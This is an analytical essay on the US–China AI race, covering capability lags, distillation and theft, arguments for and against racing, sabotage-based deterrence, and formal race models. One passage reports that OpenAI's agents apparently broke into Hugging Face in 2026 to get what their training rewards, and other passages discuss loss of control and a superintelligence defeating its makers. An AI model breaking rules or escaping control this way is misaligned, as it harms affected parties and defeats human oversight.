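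Davidson answered that the copying would speed up too, because other countries would have capable AI of their own or buy it from the leader's companies. Copying a finished product should also be easier than inventing it. He expects research on software alone to run into diminishing returns. Followers could then get AI about as good as the leader's while the industrial explosion still had years to go. Companies with rare skills, such as ASML, could also slow the leader. If the best AI company demanded most of the profit, ASML could wait a few months and work with the second-best.

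Davidson conceded that six months in the middle of a very fast intelligence explosion could be like having a million times more compute, and that a German company with older AI might then copy too slowly. The commenter conceded that if the United States had more than ten times as much compute as Israel, it would soon catch up, and that followers might nearly catch up if the industrial explosion took many years.

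The remaining disagreement was about how quickly factories and robots can multiply. Suppose a country has six months before anyone else has equally good AI, and industry elsewhere does not grow in the meantime. A country with a quarter of the world's factories and machines would have to triple them to reach half of the total, which means doubling them every 3.8 months. A country with half a percent would need to double them about every 24 days. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling would take about a year. At that rate, six months would take the larger country only from 25 to 32 percent. A head start of months would be enough to reach half only if robots very soon multiplied several times faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect.

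### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of today's lead come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a second useful measure, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points. The gap may have widened slightly, but the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

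A lag in months is imprecise because it depends on which model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6's lag was about eight months measured from GPT-5 and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). But a small percentage can represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores only 26 percent higher than the original GPT-4 of 2023. A 2.7 percent lead at that level would be about four points, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace.

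In July 2026 Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks earlier Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's results were on general benchmarks, so they don't show that he was wrong. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But a developer can choose tests that suit its model. Comparisons based on private tests have found that public ones understate the gap between US and Chinese models, perhaps by almost half, although badly configured hosting of open models may explain part of the difference.

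Still, the followers are now close enough to compete for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

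### How followers keep up

Followers have kept this close despite having far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers whether such companies can make up for having less compute by inventing better methods, copying those of other laboratories, or training on the answers of stronger models.

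According to the paper, researchers with little compute probably can't simply invent faster than richer laboratories. They have a strong reason to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several, but they have less compute for testing their ideas. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs, and these benefit the richest laboratories most.

Copying can be very quick once others know that something works. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Reasoning models work through a problem at length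 before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that they improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made them much easier to reproduce.

Staff who change companies also carry knowledge with them, to leaders as well as followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leading laboratories can also read what their rivals publish. This spread of knowledge speeds up the whole field, but it narrows the gap only if the followers learn more from the leaders than the leaders learn from them.

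Distillation does favour followers, because only a weaker model has much to gain from a stronger one's answers. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. It also takes little data. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are right.

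Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a difficult mathematics test, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. A leading laboratory can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

Espionage could close a gap more suddenly than any of these, because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished product. Davidson guesses that technology spreads much less through spying and hacking than through products on sale and published results, but he admits that AI could be an exception. There is little public evidence either way, since a successful theft may never become known. A stolen model would still need chips to run on, so theft would do more to erase an American lead in models than an American lead in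 compute.

### When a constant lag becomes a larger gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind and still lose ground. If some useful quantity doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader has 2^(L/D) times as much of it. With a lag of six months:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
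| 1 month | 64 times |

A steady doubling time therefore gives the leader a steady advantage, and the advantage grows when doublings come faster. Davidson's example of a country that stays 14 years ahead follows the same reasoning. A six-month lead may matter little now and a great deal later, which explains how Aschenbrenner and people who point to China's small lag can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

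So far, the lag in Epoch AI's index has been roughly steady in both months and points. The highest score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use reasoning. Reasoning seems to have sped up progress once, and the pace has stayed about the same since. If AI systems' work on AI research were already producing strongly compounding gains, the line should be bending upwards.

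This is only weak evidence against compounding. Equal gains on the index are not equally useful, and a few more points might help a laboratory far more when its AI is close to running its own research. Progress can also stay steady while AI contributes more, if the remaining problems are getting harder. And the compute used to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress comes from AI's own work.

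In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the speed-up from using AI in AI research was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The speed-up would then help whoever has the most compute, so the American lead could grow even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has already said the gap may be widening, though his company has an interest in getting more chips.

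### A second Great Divergence?

The "Great Divergence" is historians' term for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second one, after 25 years in which many poorer countries have grown faster than rich ones. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, followed by China and then the European Union.

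The report doesn't really answer its question. It excludes AGI, which is what would make Davidson's accelerating growth possible. Its estimates for less powerful AI range from about 1 percent to 45 percent of additional output, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45 percent and other countries gained nothing, its share of world output would stay well below half. A country that started with 25 percent of world output would end up with about 33 percent.

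Its data on models are also evidence against one country pulling away. The report describes the performance gap between countries' best models as "relatively small", and cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, with the last of them, Israel, 11 months behind the United States. However, its figures show a much larger American lead in compute.

The first Great Divergence put a group of countries ahead of the rest, but Britain didn't stay ahead of the others in that group. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but industrial technology spread to the United States and Germany anyway. This fits Davidson's view that a bloc is more likely than a single country to pull ahead, and that leaks are hard for a government to stop.

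American policy only partly tries to stop other countries from growing alongside the United States. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the Council also describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports", including an EU commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Those sales bring in money and may keep customers from turning to Chinese suppliers. They also give other countries the means to keep up, which the United States would have to withhold to outgrow them.

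## The case for winning first and the case against racing

People who think a small lead in AI could grow into lasting power over every other country disagree about whether a country should try to get there first. Some want the United States to win, others think racing would endanger the winner too, and a third group expects rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to success.

### Why Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win

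Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for winning first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* from June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, to give its owner a decisive military advantage like the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive if automated researchers squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade.

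Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about a contest between nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers and thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures.

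Aschenbrenner also thinks it matters a great deal who wins. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but a dictator with perfectly obedient robots could rule forever. He trusts democracies because they allow people to disagree and correct mistakes, though he does not claim that they have the right values.

He expects China to be a serious competitor. In 2024 he thought electricity and construction would limit the largest training sites more than chips would, so China could outbuild the United States. China's shortage of memory chips makes outbuilding look unlikely for the next few years. But he also expected China to steal American algorithms or finished models, which it could do without a larger grid.

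Finally, he argues that a longer lead would leave more room for safety. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. With two years, it could "cash in" some of the lead, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its compute to safety research. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

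Aschenbrenner calls an earlier treaty "fanciful" because countries would gain too much by cheating. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more changed little. But if being a few months ahead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty could win outright. He concedes in a footnote that, by the same logic, countries that are behind have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before it is too late.

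### The American plan to win

The US government adopted the language of a race in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. In its preamble, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The government's reasoning, given on the plan's website, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The plan's introduction, excerpted by CNAS (2025), compares the contest to the space race.

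According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*, the plan relies mainly on removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure and encouraging private companies. President Biden's executive order, which Trump had rescinded, put more weight on safeguards against harm.

The government's reasoning is quite different from Aschenbrenner's, because it appeals to setting standards and winning customers. These are ordinary first-mover advantages with no finish line. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a defined goal, and that nobody speaks of a "GDP race".

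Arguments against racing to superintelligence don't refute the whole plan. A government could speed up power plant permits and promote AI exports without trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. But the plan's language makes slowing down harder to defend, because any delay looks like helping the other side win.

### When only one side slows down

People who want to race often argue that restraint by one country would only hand the lead to its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and only their order matters:

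| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for a country whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both countries reason this way, each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the numbers. The value of both countries racing falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

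The change matters less than it sounds, because on the new numbers racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and still better if the rival races. A country with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. For restraint ever to be the better choice, racing while the rival holds back must be worth less than 3, so that a country would rather have both sides hold back than win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention one possible reason for this preference, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, but they leave it out of their table.

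They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic because one country's racing can persuade another to start. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly argues that presenting AI as a national-security contest helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. This is plausible, but a rival could also see restraint as a chance to get ahead. The argument is strongest if China is not yet racing, which is disputed.

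### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* by accepting two premises that would justify a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

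The race could cause a war before anyone has superintelligence. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- China does not realise what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides the project, which is very hard with something so large.
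- China thinks it can win, but then the race is so close that there is no time left for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The American lead disappears if China can steal the technology, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that made it. They add that a lead is most likely to become decisive if AI improves very suddenly, which would also leave the least time to work out how to control it.

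Even superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. A project run quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to prevent this.

War is probably the least certain of these dangers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman assume leaders are well informed because the case for racing depends on that assumption, but real leaders may understand enough to race without seeing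 the danger.

Whether to race also depends on how large the risks are. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building is the smaller risk. It would become the larger one if the danger of war or a coup added more than 10 percentage points to it, or if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

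They think such an agreement is possible because states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back but only if the other does too. Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if

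10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A country would need to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival would hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect. But that threshold depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50 percent sure, and if it were 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use their own formal model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

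### Losing the race, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues sorted the dangers of a race into three kinds: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of superintelligence. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent support for each other.

Racing could make the United States more likely to be overtaken, which is what people who want to race worry about most. If American talk of a race persuades China to put far more into superintelligence, the United States will face a stronger competitor and might lose.

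Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though that does not mean they expected people to lose control of it. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. Rendall and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in 2026. The break-in is good evidence that AI systems will break rules to get what their training rewards, but these systems were still weak enough for people to stop.

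Supporters of fast development reply that slowing down AI would slow down safety research too, because researchers need powerful models to study and future models could do much of the research. *Against racing to AGI* answers that many safety methods are tests, and a test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when the result is bad. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models.

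A developer could make up for this by doubling its safety staff, although developers in a race have a strong incentive to assign those people to capabilities instead. More staff would help much less with laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however many people work on them.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share safety research even if they can't agree on anything else, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would help even in a race, as long as the leaders were willing to take the time to use it.

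### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states might prevent each other from winning. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. Knowing this, no state would try to get there first. They say this situation may soon exist, and they deny that they are calling for attacks.

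The threat works only if a state can tell how far a rival's project has come. The state must also act at the right time, because an early project looks like ordinary business and a finished superintelligence might defend itself. The rival must believe that the state would carry out the attack and accept the retaliation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a system could last. An attack can destroy a data centre, but it can't undo better algorithms or chips, which will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If cyber defences improve, missiles may become the only means of attack left. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence could then start a nuclear war. Deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides accept the theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think it deserves study because it could buy time, and they can't say whether deterrence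 or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

Deterrence and the Manhattan Trap both depend on whether states would really attack. If they would, racing is very dangerous, but the threat of sabotage might also deter everyone from racing. If they wouldn't, the threat isn't credible, and the strongest reason to fear war over superintelligence disappears. It is therefore hard to argue both that racing would provoke an attack and that sabotage is not a credible threat.

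### What the disagreement depends on

Supporters and opponents of racing often agree that a decisive lead would be very valuable, so this belief alone can't settle whether a country should race. The belief gives a country more reason to race and its rival more reason to attack.

The two sides differ more clearly over the chance of losing control. If it were 1 percent, building first would look much safer than leaving a 20 percent chance to China. At 30 percent, building first would look worse, even before counting the danger of war. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

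Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A future government might care more, but the argument requires that whichever government is in office at the critical moment cares. Leaders would also have to decide at some point that they were far enough ahead, and the people Qian interviewed in Washington could not say when that would be.

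The sides also disagree about whether rivals could check that each was holding back. Aschenbrenner fears that a country could cheat and win before anyone noticed. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see, and that inspectors could tell it apart from ordinary civilian AI. They seem right that the buildings would be visible, but seeing a building doesn't reveal what happens inside, because today's largest data centres are commercial and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less compute.

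### Spending a lead of unknown size

Aschenbrenner's plan for a six-month pause assumes that the United States leads China by about two years. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead has averaged seven months and has sometimes fallen to four. A six-month pause would leave the United States one month ahead if its true lead is seven months, and two months behind if it is four.

A leader that doesn't know how large its lead is has to plan for the low end of its estimates. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be two, seven or 12 months. The average is seven months, but a six-month pause would have a one in three chance of losing the lead. To be sure of not falling behind, it could pause for only two months. If a rival might already have stolen its best model, the lowest plausible lead is close to zero and it could not safely pause.

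Better measurements would help, but Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The usual comparisons also show how long ago the leader had what its rival has now, while a leader planning a pause needs to know how soon the rival will catch up. If AI systems doubled the speed of China's research, China could make eight months' worth of progress in four.

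The leader might not need to know the size of its lead in advance if it could pause, watch its rival and resume when the rival came close. That would require very good intelligence about secret projects. But a country with such good intelligence could also detect many treaty violations, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's reason for rejecting a treaty. It would still need enough time to respond after catching a rival cheating.

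Using compute for safety looks more practical than using months of a lead, because chips are easier to count than capabilities. Even on the highest estimate of China's compute, American developers could use half of theirs for safety research and still have almost three times as much as China for everything else. But competing companies own these chips, and a company that gave half its compute to safety might stay ahead of China and still fall behind its American competitors. The leading American laboratories would probably have to do it together.

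## Models in which safety costs speed

Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead assumes that safety takes time or compute that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Several mathematical models use the same assumption to calculate how much safety rivals would choose if each wanted to finish first. The models are much too simple to predict what the United States or China will do, but they show how the danger depends on the size of a lead, the hostility between rivals and what each side knows. Their results sometimes contradict common arguments for racing.

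### How much safety a lead buys

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

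A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, since it might cause a disaster itself. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as

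(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The follower would then have to choose a safety level below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win.

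This supports the claim that a longer lead leaves more room for safety, but only if enmity stays the same. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level stays at 0.5. Export controls or talk of dominance could have this effect.

Sharing the prize reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the companies value those donations as much as winning, a pledge of half the profits halves the effective enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety then rises from 0.5 to 1. If they consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.8.

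The pledge has to be credible, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This problem is worse between governments, which fear domination more than lost profits. In this model, Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits with China makes the race safer only if China believes the offer while it can still choose to cut corners on safety.

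### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. They may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. The model assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. A large µ means that capability matters much more than taking shortcuts. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster when e = 1:

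| Teams | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Ignorance is always the safest. A team that knows nothing can gain from a small cut in safety only if the race happens to be close. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when

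es/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

Once the teams know that the race is close, a small cut can decide it, and they cut much more.

If teams know only their own capability, the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The strongest team still wins, so the danger is high only when every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. If all teams' capabilities are public, the danger is high whenever the top two teams are close in capability. Public information can still be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low.

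More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together, and each team has less to lose from a shortcut because it would probably not have won anyway. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. At µ = 8 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 1.6 percent with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

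These results complicate the case for measuring a lead precisely, because a measurement that helps a leader plan a pause might also reveal to everyone that the race is close. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true in 2026, when public benchmarks put Chinese models only months behind American ones. However, secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

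### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Two states choose their safety as before, and each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m = 1, 88 percent if m = 10 and almost 100 percent if m = 50.

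More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a shortcut is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities is harmful. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each state know only its own.

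They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. AI partly fits this description. Larger training runs have fairly reliably produced better models, but new methods such as reasoning can change who is ahead. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could decide the race, it is close to the case in which published measurements do harm.

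Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. They also consider races in which the losing side's carelessness can cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous because each side's caution helps protect both but slows only that side.

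*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Distillation or theft that closed the gap would then make the race more dangerous. But when the rivals are very hostile, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. A likely reason is that a hostile state with little hope of winning safely would rather risk using the unsafe technology.

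Amodei advises democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. In Armstrong's model a larger lead always makes the leader safer, but a follower that can deploy its own dangerous system might become more reckless as it falls further behind, which is a problem for this advice. The leader could instead share some of its knowledge in exchange for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. It finds that when the rewards of being first are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

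### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy whoever has earned more rather than calculate their best choice, as players in the previous models do. They race in pairs over many rounds. A safe player pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player moves at a higher speed v. The unsafe player has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and in any round it might be caught and lose that round's income. Some players are always safe, others are always unsafe, and a third group starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

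If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe players share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being safe if

1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v.

That does not mean they will be safe, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Adding up the results against both kinds of rival gives 1/2 for safe play and (3/2)v(1 − p) for unsafe play. Safe play spreads only if

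1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

At v = 1.5 the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and the case for regulation depends on where the risk lies:

- **Above 78 percent:** players choose safety anyway, so regulation changes nothing.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent:** everyone would be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads. Regulation helps.
- **Below 33 percent:** unsafe play spreads and leaves the players better off. Forcing them to be safe does harm.

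Regulation helps over a wider range when there are more rivals, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and take the prize. In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, so safe strategies do well. Players can then be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues find that weaker monitoring can make them better off.

The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on measuring welfare by the players' average payoff. A company may accept a 30 percent chance of losing everything if it gets to market much faster, but people outside the race would not accept that risk if the setback were a pandemic or an attack on the power grid. In a short race, the thresholds stay the same when the racers share the damage, but counting damage to everyone else would make safety worthwhile at a much lower risk.

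### People in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The choices also earned points:

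| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After round five, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

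Players have a strong incentive to cut corners even at the highest risk level. In a nine-round race where the chance of a setback can reach 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

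Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that participants would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that participants were not behaving as the model predicted. In that group, 69 percent of participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so its higher rate of Unsafe choices can't be clearly attributed to lower risk.

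The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round, with odds about 2.4 times as high. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that it does not show that one choice caused the next.

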